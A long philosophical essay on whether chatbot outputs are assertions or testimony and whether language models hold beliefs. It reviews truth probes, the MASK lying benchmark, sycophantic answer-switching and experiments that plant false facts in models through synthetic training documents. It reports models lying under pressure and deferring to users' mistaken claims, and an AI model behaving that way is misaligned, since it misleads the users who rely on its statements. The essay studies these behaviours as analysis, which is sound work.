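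Almotahari also questions whether models understand what they write. Someone who understands what it is to win at chess knows both which final positions count as wins and that players normally try to reach them. Similarly, following the philosopher Michael Dummett, Almotahari holds that someone who understands what it is for an English sentence to be true knows how to use truth to govern what she asserts. A model that can't care about getting things right for its hearer would seem not to know this. Inability doesn't always imply ignorance, since a violinist with an injured hand still knows how to play. But Almotahari thinks that a model lacks something it needs, rather than being impeded as the violinist is. The argument faces the same difficulties about respect, and Almotahari presents it only as a challenge to those who think that models know English.

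### Whether the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions. If they are right, the model that answered "dangerous" didn't say anything about the two medicines, so it can't have asserted anything about them.

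In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, a woman called Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what Sita said was false. Her words therefore meant what she intended, not what her hearers had every reason to think she meant. Intentions also seem to settle what "tall" means when Sita says that Malik is quite tall. Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, which is tall for a boy his age but short for a human being.

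Not every word is ambiguous, so these cases don't show that a model's outputs never mean anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point by arguing that any set of sounds or marks could have endlessly many interpretations. Linguistic conventions favour some of these, but a speaker's intentions determine which conventions she is using. When Sita says "There is something in the boot", the sentence may be about a car in British English or footwear in Canadian English, and her intentions determine which she is speaking.

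The extension to all words is the weakest part of the argument. In the answer "No, I believe that is dangerous", the intentions of the user, who asked about taking two medicines together, could fix what "that" refers to. In discussing "tall", Hattiangadi and Schoubye set aside cases in which a model is "piggy-backing" on what the user has written. Since chatbots mostly write replies, this exception could cover much of what they produce. It doesn't cover "dangerous" if the user never used the word. For that, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need their general argument about conventions, but they also concede that conventions limit what a speaker can mean. Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car when talking to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to think they will understand her. Hattiangadi and Schoubye still need to show that conventions can't fix a meaning when there is no rival intention.

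Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, gives examples of language that seems to work without the intentions Grice described. If someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" on a piece of paper, a passer-by can still read it as information about the weather. Another example is a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie. These are good objections to making Grice's full analysis a condition of using language. They are less damaging to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, whose bat example requires only that Sita mean the animal, as the two-year-old presumably means the cookie.

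Their claim that models lack the right intentions rests partly on how models learn. A model trained only on text, they argue, has no information about the things that words refer to, so it can't intend to refer to them. They add that the way models process information doesn't give them the necessary attitudes either. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea replies to an argument of this kind by observing that a description of neurons firing mentions no intentions, yet people have them. This shows that we can't infer that a system has no intentions just because we find none in its parts, but it gives no reason to think that a model has any.

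Williams and Bayne offer some positive evidence, citing work by Todd and colleagues, who found compact internal states in language models that correspond to tasks such as translating into Spanish or naming a country's capital. The researchers could start or stop a task across a wide range of texts by intervening on these states. Williams and Bayne think such states may guide action in some of the ways intentions do. But a state that makes a model name capitals falls short of an intention to refer to Paris, and further short of an intention to inform anyone about it. Williams and Bayne also point out that most leading systems now process images and sound, which weakens the objection about text.

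Hattiangadi and Schoubye regard a language model's outputs as meaningless, but they accept that people can acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from them. A patient could therefore learn from a model that two medicines are dangerous together, although on their view the model has not told her so.

### An announcement at the airport

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker. They argue that the announcement sounds the same and has the same function in both cases, and that passengers gain knowledge from it for the same reason. They use the terms "quasi-assertion" and "quasi-testimony" for a machine's output if the machine's makers designed it to produce something that resembles testimony to those who receive it, and if the output conforms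 to a standard sufficiently like those that apply to human testimony.

Almotahari argues that the passengers' knowledge has a different explanation in the two cases, since only the employee can cooperate with them. But Almotahari makes an exception for an employee who is performing a task mindlessly, and that may describe someone who reads gate numbers off a screen all day. Passengers would then be relying mostly on the system that put the number there. The example is therefore a good reason to think that the speaker contributes less to some human announcements than it seems.

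The example of an airport loudspeaker tells us less about a chatbot that answers a medical question. The airport has decided in advance what the loudspeaker will announce and can be taken to speak through it, but usually nobody has decided what a chatbot will say. Williams and Bayne report that Freiman (2024) draws attention to this difference in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*. They also object that the definition of quasi-testimony covers the date a camera prints on a photograph, so it can't capture what is distinctive about advanced chatbots.

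Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, wants to drop the intermediate category for the opposite reason, arguing that we can accept AI testimony without it. This would simplify the terminology, but a user would still need to know whether she could hold anyone to what a chatbot said, which is one of the differences the prefix "quasi-" helped to mark.

### Learning to assert by degrees

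Williams and Bayne prefer to compare chatbots with toddlers. If you ask a toddler what she did today and she says "Zoo!", it is hard to say whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may only partly understand the word, have little idea of what you know, and not yet care about being thought truthful. They call such a child a "proto-asserter", because she has only some of the features of an asserter, or has them in a limited form. They think present chatbots are proto-asserters too, though for a different mix of reasons.

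Williams and Bayne use the idea of a proto-asserter to answer the usual objections. They reply to the objection that a model without a body can't understand "red" by pointing out that blind people can have a partial grasp of the word. They admit that models' ability to reason about other minds is at best brittle, but they don't think a proto-asserter needs as much of it as Grice's theory requires. Models may also have states somewhat like beliefs. Williams and Bayne think toddlers are probably closer to asserting than models are.

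Green and Michel object that asserting and promising aren't matters of degree. They and those who think asserting does come in degrees could both be partly right, because someone can acquire an ability gradually even if each exercise of it either counts or doesn't. For example, a child learns chess gradually, though each move she makes is either legal or illegal. We would still need to know which of a proto-asserter's utterances are assertions.

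The sanction requirement is a particular problem for Williams and Bayne, who think chatbots are partway to asserting because they may meet two of Butlin and Viebahn's three conditions. If losing credibility must be bad for a speaker before anyone can sanction her, a model that meets only the other two conditions hasn't been partly sanctioned, any more than the thermometer has. A toddler is different because things can already go badly for her, even if her reputation doesn't matter to her yet.

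Cappelen and Dever would change the concept of assertion so that it applies to machines. They expect that philosophers who set aside the merely human features of communication will find such a concept. That may well happen, but Williams and Bayne reply that someone would have to develop the new theory and show that it was better than the existing ones, which Cappelen and Dever haven't attempted.

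### Pretending that the chatbot asserts

According to Mallory's fictionalism, a chatbot makes no assertions, but people who use it pretend that it does. The chatbot is a prop, like a cardboard box that children pretend is a fire engine. The user can be pretending even though she really does leave the second packet in the drawer, because people can acquire real beliefs by playing along with something they know to be false. If I tell you that Reggio Calabria is on the toe of Italy, we are both treating Italy as a boot, and you now know where to look for the town.

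The view also fits the way developers give a model a persona. Schlangen recommends telling users that talking to a chatbot is like watching improvised theatre in which an actor plays someone talking to them.

Williams and Bayne object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, and treats the chatbot only as a more effective prop. They think language models are closer than calculators to being speakers. Mallory can accept that the two machines differ greatly inside and still deny that the difference amounts to asserting. The more serious limitation is that the user can't learn from the pretence when to believe what the character says. She has to know something about the machine. Mallory's comparison with measurement, repeated in the title of Mallory (2025), *Large Language models are stochastic measuring devices*, suggests treating the machine as an instrument.

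### What people's judgements about lying machines can show

Ordinary users might not accept that they are pretending. Markus Kneer's *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021) explores how the ordinary concept of lying applies to artificial agents, and Almotahari lists Kneer among the philosophers who think that machines can make assertions. On the usual definitions, a liar asserts something, so people who say that a robot lied imply that it made an assertion.

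How much these judgments show depends on what people were told about the robot. If the robot in the story knew the truth and wanted to hide it, people who call its statement a lie are using the word correctly. Their answers count against the view that "a lying machine" is a contradiction in terms, because they show that the ordinary concept of lying isn't reserved for human beings, but they don't show that any existing model knows the truth or wants to hide it.

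If the story describes only what the robot did, people who call it a liar may be assuming that it intended to deceive. They may also be speaking loosely. Almotahari points out that we say a printer "says" the ink is low without supposing that it says things as people do. Asking the people who call the robot a liar whether it meant to deceive anyone, and whether it deserves blame, would help to separate these possibilities, although people can speak loosely about blame too.

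Such judgements matter more if assertion is a social practice. Schlangen quotes the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that being committed to a claim is a social status, which exists because members of a community treat one another as having it. If so, a machine could be committed to its statements partly because people are ready to hold it to them. Their readiness probably wouldn't be enough by itself, since the people of a town could agree to treat a statue as owing them money and the statue would still never pay.

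### What depends on giving one's word

Butlin and Viebahn's sanction requirement and Almotahari's argument about respect both concern a speaker's relationship to her hearers. They are serious objections to the idea that a model can give its word, so they matter a great deal if the deliberate-act view is right. The same is true of the objection that models reason poorly about other minds, because someone who gives her word has to know roughly what she is offering and to whom.

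These objections matter much less on the direct-expression view, since a system that didn't care what anyone thought of it, and couldn't be insulted, might still hold a belief for reasons and reconsider it when challenged. But a system with no beliefs couldn't testify on this view, however well it handled challenges.

A 1973 remark by Bernard Williams suggests that to assert something, a speaker must also be able to say what she doesn't believe. If so, a machine that could only state its own conclusions would not be asserting them, even though it would never mislead anyone about them.

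Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument applies to both views, because a model whose outputs have no meaning could not assert anything under either one. Williams's definition requires the speaker to utter a sentence that means what she believes, and a speaker who gives her word must give it for a particular claim.

On the evidence view, a user doesn't have to decide whether the model has asserted anything, though part of her reason for relying on its outputs may be that training gave them the function of describing things.

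## Whether a language model has beliefs that its statements express

Bernard Williams and Owens hold different forms of the direct-expression view. On this view, "They're dangerous together", said of two medicines, is testimony because it puts the speaker's belief into words. If a language model has no belief about the medicines, a user who trusts its answer can't take over a belief from it.

Philosophers disagree about how to find out whether a language model has beliefs. Cappelen and Dever, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, start from the fact that people are good at recognising when someone has answered a question, and recognise it in chatbots too. They argue that answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so if we are justified in saying that a chatbot answered, we are also justified in saying that it has beliefs. A sceptic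 will probably reject the first step and say that a chatbot answers questions only in the loose sense in which a search engine does. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein think that what a model says is not enough to settle the matter, and propose looking inside the network.

### Four standards for a belief

An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by offering her a choice of bets, such as a dollar if it rains tomorrow or a dollar if it snows. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this doesn't work with a language model, which can't receive the dollar and might not care about it. But researchers can record everything that happens inside a network and alter any part of it, which they can't do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside the network for something that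 marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They set four standards for such a mark, each of which it can meet to varying degrees.

The mark should be accurate on questions the model should be able to answer. If a model marked "Paris is in France" as false about half the time, the mark couldn't help explain why the model gives good travel advice. Researchers can't use "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" for this test, because they don't agree on the answer.

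The way a network marks sentences as true or false should also be coherent. A network that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" the same mark as "the dog is to the left of the cup". If the mark changed when only the wording changed, it would track the sentences rather than what they state.

Uniformity means that researchers can read the mark in the same way whatever the subject. A method learned from sentences about cities should also work for sentences about numbers or medicines. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they want uniformity partly for convenience. A network that tracked truth differently for every subject would have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read its belief on a question that people haven't settled.

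Finally, the network has to use the mark. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. In their example, it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its internal activity so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and it recommends the newspaper instead. This would be evidence that the mark had been guiding its advice.

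None of these standards involves reasons. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking whether a model's beliefs were reasonable given its training text, but chose accuracy because it is much easier to test. On the direct-expression view, however, a speaker is answerable for her belief, so she must be able to reconsider it when somebody gives her a reason to. A network could meet all four standards and still be unable to do this, so they are at best a minimum requirement for testimony.

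### Reading truth from a network's activity

To look for such a mark, researchers use a probe, a small separate program that takes some of the network's internal activity as its input. A network represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of steps, called layers. A researcher feeds it many sentences that she knows to be true or false and copies out the list at the last token of each, often the full stop. She then looks for a set of weights that separates the true sentences from the false ones. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results to get a score *s*, and gives the probability that the sentence is true as

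1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

With only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, and weights of 2 and −1, the score would be 2.5 and the probability about 0.92. Real lists contain thousands of numbers. Researchers call the set of weights a "truth direction" because it defines a direction in the space of possible lists. The main test is whether the weights also work on sentences that weren't used to train the probe.

Early probes did well on new sentences similar to their training sentences and badly on others. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported high accuracy on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the sentences contained "not". When they tested the probe on negated sentences about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probe had been trained on some other negated sentences. Probes that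 Burns and colleagues had trained for coherence instead of accuracy also failed on negations.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi provided part of the explanation in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026). They trained a separate probe at every layer of four models and reported mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true sentence above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means every pair is ranked the wrong way round. Probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such sentences from layer 4 on. On sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0. Probes trained the same way on the middle and later layers could rank both kinds of sentence correctly.

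A simplified picture helps explain this. Suppose that the early layers register only whether the city and the country go together. "Paris is in France" then correctly gets a high score. "Paris is not in France" also gets a high score, though it is false, and "Paris is not in Australia" gets a low score, though it is true. The probe would be right about every plain sentence and wrong about every negated one. Later layers would then take account of the "not". This picture fits the measurements by Poulis and colleagues, who found that the signal that reverses under negation is stronger at layer 7, the two signals are about equal at layer 12, and the signal that ignores negation is stronger after that.

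So failure on negation doesn't show that the network lacks a coherent mark, since researchers may have looked for it too early in the computation. But Poulis and colleagues also found that probes became less reliable when the task required reasoning, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany or checking whether (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. Even an instruction to judge whether the sentence was correct changed the direction the probe found.

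Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested uniformity on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They used statements true by definition, empirical facts, logical truths, facts within fiction and descriptions of ethical conduct. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others, but scored about 0.55, close to guessing, on what they call sycophantic lying. To collect examples, they asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and preferred a different answer. They paired cases in which the model switched to the user's answer with cases in which it stuck to its own.

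A person who defers to an expert isn't lying, and she may have changed her mind. If a sycophantic model has done the same, a probe that finds no lie is working properly. But when Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds of statement together, it also picked out the sycophantic answers, so something in the network does differ when the model switches its answer. It is harder to say whether that difference is disbelief or only the presence of a disagreement.

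The single probe's success suggests that the network has a mark of truth that holds across many subjects, but the evidence that the network uses that mark is weak. When Ying and colleagues altered a smaller model's activity along the general direction, the signal that best meets the standard of uniformity, the model became slightly less inclined to prefer correct answers to factual questions. Altering activity along most of the subject-specific directions slightly increased this preference, although the direction specific to sycophantic answers reduced it even more than the general one did.

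By 2026, researchers could read fairly well from a network whether a simple factual statement was true, and they had explained one famous failure, but they hadn't found a mark that clearly met all four standards. These studies used open models from 2024, which are well behind the systems people now consult. The mark may be clearer in newer networks, or researchers may need a different method to find it.

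### What models say under pressure

Another way to look for beliefs is to compare a model's answers in different situations. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided it answers related questions consistently. If the model says something different under pressure, they count that as a lie.

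Their test has 1,500 examples. Each combines a factual question that has a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, with a human-written prompt that gives the model some reason to say something false. A prompt might cast the model as a drug company's press officer and have a journalist ask about side effects. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in the benchmark. Some prompts invite the model to stand by a falsehood it has already produced. Others ask it to invent statistics or to continue a half-written draft full of falsehoods.

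In a separate conversation, Ren and colleagues ask the model about the same matter three times in neutral terms. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions. A second language model notes which answer each reply gives, and a program compares the answers. If the answers conflict, Ren and colleagues record that the model has no belief on the matter and don't count anything it says about it as a lie.

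Of the ten models for which Ren and colleagues list exact figures, Grok 2 lied most often, on 63.0% of the examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, on 26.6%. GPT-4o lied on 44.5%. Many of the remaining replies were evasive, and no model that Ren and colleagues show was plainly honest on more than 46% of the examples. Models trained with more computing power were more often right when asked neutrally, but they tended to lie more. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

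Ren and colleagues checked the procedure in two ways. They labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4% of them. Also, after GPT-4o replied, they sent a message that took it out of its role and asked, in effect, whether it had told the truth. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly been honest or dishonest.

The pleasing pharmacist had a similar gap between her opinion and what she told customers. But some mismatches in the benchmark may not be lies. Ren and colleagues define lying as including an intention to mislead, but they rely on the design of their examples to ensure that intention rather than testing for it. If a user asks for an article full of falsehoods and the model writes it, the model hasn't misled the user, who knows the article is false. The article may deceive its readers, but it isn't obvious that the model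 has asserted anything to them.

The experiment shows that many of a model's statements don't come from its answer to a neutral question. A user who takes one of those statements to express a belief has misunderstood it, whether or not it is a lie. But the experiment can't show that the neutral answer expresses a belief either. That answer might be just another response to a certain kind of prompt, a plain question from a stranger. Ren and colleagues' best reply is that neutral answers are consistent with one another, and more often so in larger models. There would be no reason to expect either result if the answers were unconnected responses.

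### Facts that researchers have planted

If a model believes something, that belief should also affect what it does when nobody has asked about it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this by giving models false beliefs and seeing how widely those beliefs affected their behavior. In one case, they trained a model to believe that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

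Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of planting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested 24 false facts, mostly one at a time. Some were plausible reports about recent events, some were technical claims that sound right, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and a few were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The first method was to put the false fact in the model's instructions, in the most persuasive form they could find. The second was to edit the parts of the network that seemed to store the true fact. For the third, they had a language model write 40,000 documents from a world in which the false fact was true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and trained Llama further on these, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

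The model trained on documents about cakes both repeated the figure and applied it to other tasks. Slocum and colleagues asked such models to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. On tasks like these, the models usually answered in line with the planted claim, unless it was absurd. Models that had only read the false claim in their instructions usually did the same. Editing the network mostly failed, because it often changed one consequence of a fact and left the others unchanged.

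When challenged, the instructed models often gave up the false fact, while the models trained on documents mostly kept it. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second language model argue against the false fact for four turns, and the models trained on documents sometimes tried to persuade it instead. Longer reasoning made hardly any difference either. One model considered that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

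Results from probes were mixed. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the planted statements as true, including those that the model had only read in its instructions and would soon abandon. A probe can therefore classify a statement as true even when the model doesn't hold it very firmly. Slocum and colleagues then planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and trained probes to catch the false ones. These probes caught most of the false facts, but not the most plausible. They missed every false report about events after the model's original training, and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues warn that the model may not disbelieve even the facts the probes caught, because the forged documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary text does, and the probes may have detected that difference.

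The absurd facts produced the oddest behaviour. A model trained to believe in the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when Slocum and colleagues showed it a passage stating the law and asked what was wrong. A student who had memorised a wrong formula and never compared it with what she knew might do something similar. But if someone pointed out the conflict, she would normally be embarrassed and give up either the formula or her objection to it. If the model still used the law and still called it false after the conflict was pointed out, neither its calculation nor its criticism would clearly express a belief.

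It is more natural to say that the model believed what it said about the cake temperature, because the same change in the network altered what it said, what it programmed and what it estimated. Its grounds were terrible because they were forged documents, but a person who had read nothing else about baking would be in the same position. On the direct-expression view, someone who took the model's word for the temperature would inherit those grounds, as the patient inherits the pharmacist's when the pharmacist relies on badly run trials.

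Researchers are also trying to make a model's beliefs as easy to set as its instructions. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), they trained a model once, on documents about many facts. Each document stated the relevant fact at the top, so that the model would learn to treat any fact placed there like something it already knew. It came close to the separately trained models on some tests but fell short on others, and the rate of belief was still rising as they added more facts to the training. If the method succeeds, changing a line of the prompt could make a model believe one thing in one conversation and the opposite in the next.

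### Whose belief it is

So far "the model" has stood for several things. It may be the trained network, which is the same in every conversation; the persona, normally a helpful assistant; or the instance, which is the network as it runs in a single conversation, with everything the user and the company have put into that conversation.

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan thinks of a chatbot as playing a role. On his account, the network can continue a conversation as any of a range of characters who fit what has been said so far, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on. He illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot can say "I'm thinking of an object" without having chosen one, whereas a person who says this normally has. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers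 equally well.

On this account, the speaker of "I believe that is dangerous" is the assistant, who is a character. We can say that the assistant believes it, much as we can say that Sherlock Holmes believes the butler did it. But a reader doesn't learn about real butlers from Holmes, whereas the user wants to know about real medicines. If she learns something about them, it is because the network has information about them and the assistant is the sort of character who states it correctly. A network with the same information could also produce a character who gives false medical advice.

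The planted facts also support the view that the beliefs belong to the network, because the network carries them into every conversation. But a network trained on the whole internet has also learned what flat-earthers say and can say it fluently. A mark of truth inside the network doesn't settle which of these things it believes either. Ying and colleagues' probes marked "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true in the same way as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level". People also call both sentences correct, but they know that only one is about the world. Ying and colleagues also cite work by Long and colleagues, who found that when a model is instructed to deceive, probes track the answer it is supposed to give rather than the facts, so the mark in that case seems to depend on the role the model is playing.

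A model may tell one user that two medicines are dangerous together and tell another that they are safe. If a pharmacist did this, we would suppose that she had changed her mind, was lying to one of them, or didn't know the answer. The model starts the second conversation with no memory of the first, so it can't have changed its mind in the ordinary way.

Chance may have produced the difference, because the software picks each token partly at random. One could check by asking the same neutral question a hundred times. If the model answers "dangerous" 98 times, the other two answers are slips and are weak evidence of what it believes. If it answers "dangerous" 55 times, it probably has no view. The 55 doesn't measure its degree of confidence, however. As Millière and Buckner report, Keeling and Street argue that such counts depend on settings the user can change, such as how much randomness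 the software allows. The network's own probabilities don't measure confidence either, because they are probabilities of words. Probability is divided among "dangerous", "risky" and "not advisable", even though all three amount to the same advice.

The second user may instead have mentioned a low dose or pasted in a new study. The two instances then have different information, and each may be right to say what it did, like two pharmacists who have seen different patients' notes. Herrmann and Levinstein think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within one conversation, but leave open whether beliefs must be stable over longer periods. If neither rule applies across conversations, we could say that each instance has its own belief and that the two disagree.

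Alternatively, the second user may have given the model a role, or the company may have instructed it to reassure people. In either case, its answer to him isn't what it would say if asked neutrally. In Ren and colleagues' follow-up test, GPT-4o often acknowledged this difference once it was out of the role.

For ordinary factual questions, the most defensible view seems to be that the assistant's belief is the answer it consistently gives across many neutral conversations, and that an instance expresses this belief when nothing in the conversation has changed that answer. On this view, the network stores the belief, as memory does for the pharmacist, who keeps her belief about the medicines although she has forgotten the trials. The instance makes the statement, and the user can ask it for reasons until the conversation ends. This division raises the question of which one is the believer,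 which doesn't arise for the pharmacist because the same person learned the fact, remembers it and states it.

### Sincere and performative assertion in Claude's constitution

Developers need a rule for telling which of a model's statements are supposed to express its views. Anthropic includes one in its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character and conduct it wants them to have. The constitution's honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, in which Claude itself claims that something is true, but not to performative assertions, which both sides understand are not direct expressions of Claude's own views. So Claude isn't lying when it writes a persuasive essay, a list of counterarguments or a villain's speech at a user's request.

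Moran's exam candidate shows why such a distinction is useful. He and his teacher both know he is reciting the lectures, so nobody should take his word about the Civil War. The distinction also answers an objection that Shanahan's account might suggest, which is that everything the assistant says is a performance because the assistant is a role. On Anthropic's definition, what it says would be a performance only if the user understood it as one, and a woman who asks about two medicines usually doesn't. Mallory, who thinks users engage in make-believe with chatbots, would have to disagree.

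Anthropic's definition leads to different verdicts from Ren and colleagues'. When a user asks for an article of false claims, both the user and the model know that it doesn't give the model's opinion. The article is performative under Anthropic's definition, so if Claude should refuse to write it, the reason must be the harm it might do, not that writing it would be lying. Ren and colleagues count it as a lie because its eventual readers may believe it. Anthropic's classification is closer to the ordinary one, since we don't usually call a ghostwriter a liar for a speech someone else delivers, although we may think badly of him.

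The case is harder when only one side knows about the arrangement. Suppose a company secretly instructs a model to call every combination of medicines dangerous. The company knows that the answers aren't the model's view, but the user doesn't. Since the user and the model don't share this understanding, the answer isn't performative, and it is dishonest by the standard for sincere assertions whenever the model believes the combination is safe.

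That last condition shows that the rule assumes the model has beliefs. A developer can ask a model to state sincerely only what it believes, but the request is definite only where the model believes something. It may well have beliefs about cake temperatures. But if its neutral answers to a question vary with the wording, it has no view to report, and the honest reply would be that it doesn't know.

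### Expressing a belief and producing a match

Suppose a developer rewards a model for saying what it holds to be true. The training might tie the model's statements more closely to its information about medicines, so that it says "dangerous" because it has that information. Or it might teach the model a separate habit of producing sentences that agree with the information. Nobody could tell the two models apart by their answers when training ended. If the information later changed, the first model's answers would change with it, while the second would keep giving the answers it had learned.

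Slocum and colleagues' work comes close to this test, though they designed it for another purpose. They trained models on documents, not on answers to users, and the models' answers changed. Repeating sentences from the documents could explain some of this change, but it doesn't as easily explain the oven software or the maintenance budget. When they instead edited a network directly, the model often stated the new fact without drawing its consequences. That looks much more like the messenger in Williams's example, who passes on a sentence he doesn't understand.

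On the direct-expression view, whether a statement expresses a belief depends on whether the belief determines what the speaker says. A model's statements can therefore express its beliefs even though its honesty comes from training. Parents train children to say what they think, partly by rewarding them, and a child who has learned to do this still expresses her own belief when she admits that she broke the vase.

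A high honesty score doesn't show that a language model has beliefs that its statements express. Ren and colleagues trained two older models to bring their internal activity closer to what it was when they were instructed to be honest, and the models' honesty scores rose by 6.6 and 13.1 percentage points. But the score measures agreement between the answers a model gives under pressure and those it gives in neutral conditions, so a developer could raise it by changing either set of answers. A model that had learned to give the same convenient answer in every situation would never contradict itself and would be scored as perfectly honest.

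There is also an argument that the right kind of training helps give a model beliefs in the first place. A state can represent something only if it can be wrong about it. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with a frog whose brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. The frog has mistaken a bee for a fly only if its response is *supposed* to be to flies, and a common view is that evolution settles this, because the response was useful for catching flies. Mollo and Millière argue that post-training can do the same for a language model. When people reward factually accurate answers, training keeps the internal states that lead to them, and those states acquire the function of representing the world accurately.

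If that is correct, training a model to be accurate changes more than its sentences. But people can only reward what seems accurate to them. When they rate an answer about taking two medicines together, they can look up the combination, so the internal states that produce the answer may acquire the function of tracking what the medicines do. They can't check the words "I believe" in the same way. They can reward those words for sounding appropriately confident or modest, and a model can learn to sound that way whatever it believes.

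## Whether a language model can report its own beliefs and feelings

A model could use the words "I believe" correctly without examining itself. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that people usually answer questions about their beliefs by thinking about the subject of the belief, rather than by searching their minds for the belief and describing it. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the state of the world, just as you would if asked whether there will be one.

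### Thinking about medicines to find out what one believes

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, follow the philosopher Alex Byrne in calling this procedure "transparent". A pharmacist who uses it follows a rule roughly like this: if the two medicines are dangerous together, say that you believe they are. The rule works even though it looks like a bad argument, given that medicines can be dangerous without her believing it. She can apply it only once she has concluded, and so believes, that they are dangerous. Her report about herself is therefore true even if she is wrong about the medicines.

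Nothing in this explanation is specific to humans. If a model's information about the medicines leads it to answer "Yes" when a user asks whether they are dangerous, the same information could lead it to answer "Yes, I believe so" when she asks what it believes. Moran conceded that sincerity might be worthless if speakers were typically mistaken about their own beliefs. Evans's observation suggests why people typically aren't mistaken, at least on ordinary subjects, and a model that had beliefs might avoid mistakes in the same way.

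It would avoid the mistake only if both answers depended on the same information. If developers trained a model to say that, as an AI, it has no beliefs, the model would treat the user's question as one about AI, and she would learn nothing about its view of the medicines. One could test for this by planting a false fact in the model, as Slocum and colleagues did with the baking temperature, and checking whether its answer to "Do you believe that?" changes along with its other answers.

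Evans's procedure doesn't tell a person *how* she reached a belief. If a user asks a model to add two numbers and then explain how it did so, thinking about the numbers shows only how someone could add them. A model trained on arithmetic textbooks might well describe carrying the one. Anthropic's researchers found in 2025 that a model's account of its mental arithmetic did not match the computation inside the network. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, mentions this kind of failure alongside models' claims to know things they don't, and not to know things they do. Singh and colleagues cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who reported in 1977 that people, too, often make up explanations of their own behaviour.

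The procedure doesn't help with feelings either. If a user asks whether a model is enjoying their conversation about medicines, facts about medicines won't answer the question. The model could consider whether such conversations are enjoyable, but then it would be estimating how people usually find them.

Some philosophers hold that introspection also requires a system to represent its own states *as* its own. Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a network's activity exceeds some threshold. The program might be right every time without monitoring anything in the relevant sense. Most experiments on language models test for this stronger ability, or at least for information about the model that an outsider couldn't get. A model could therefore fail them and still report its beliefs correctly by Evans's method.

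### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can predict their own behavior. The researchers asked a model to suppose it had received a certain prompt and name a property of the answer it would have given, such as its second letter or whether it was an even number. The model had to reply immediately, without written reasoning. The researchers then gave it the prompt in a separate conversation and compared its actual answer with the prediction.

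Language models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would, until they were trained for the task. Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on new kinds of prompt from 32.6% to 49.4%. An observer could also learn to predict a model from such examples, so the researchers trained a second model on the same examples of the first one's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself about 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model.

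In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to behave differently without giving it examples of predictions about its new behaviour. Its predictions still changed to match, which they wouldn't have done if the model had simply memorised a description of itself.

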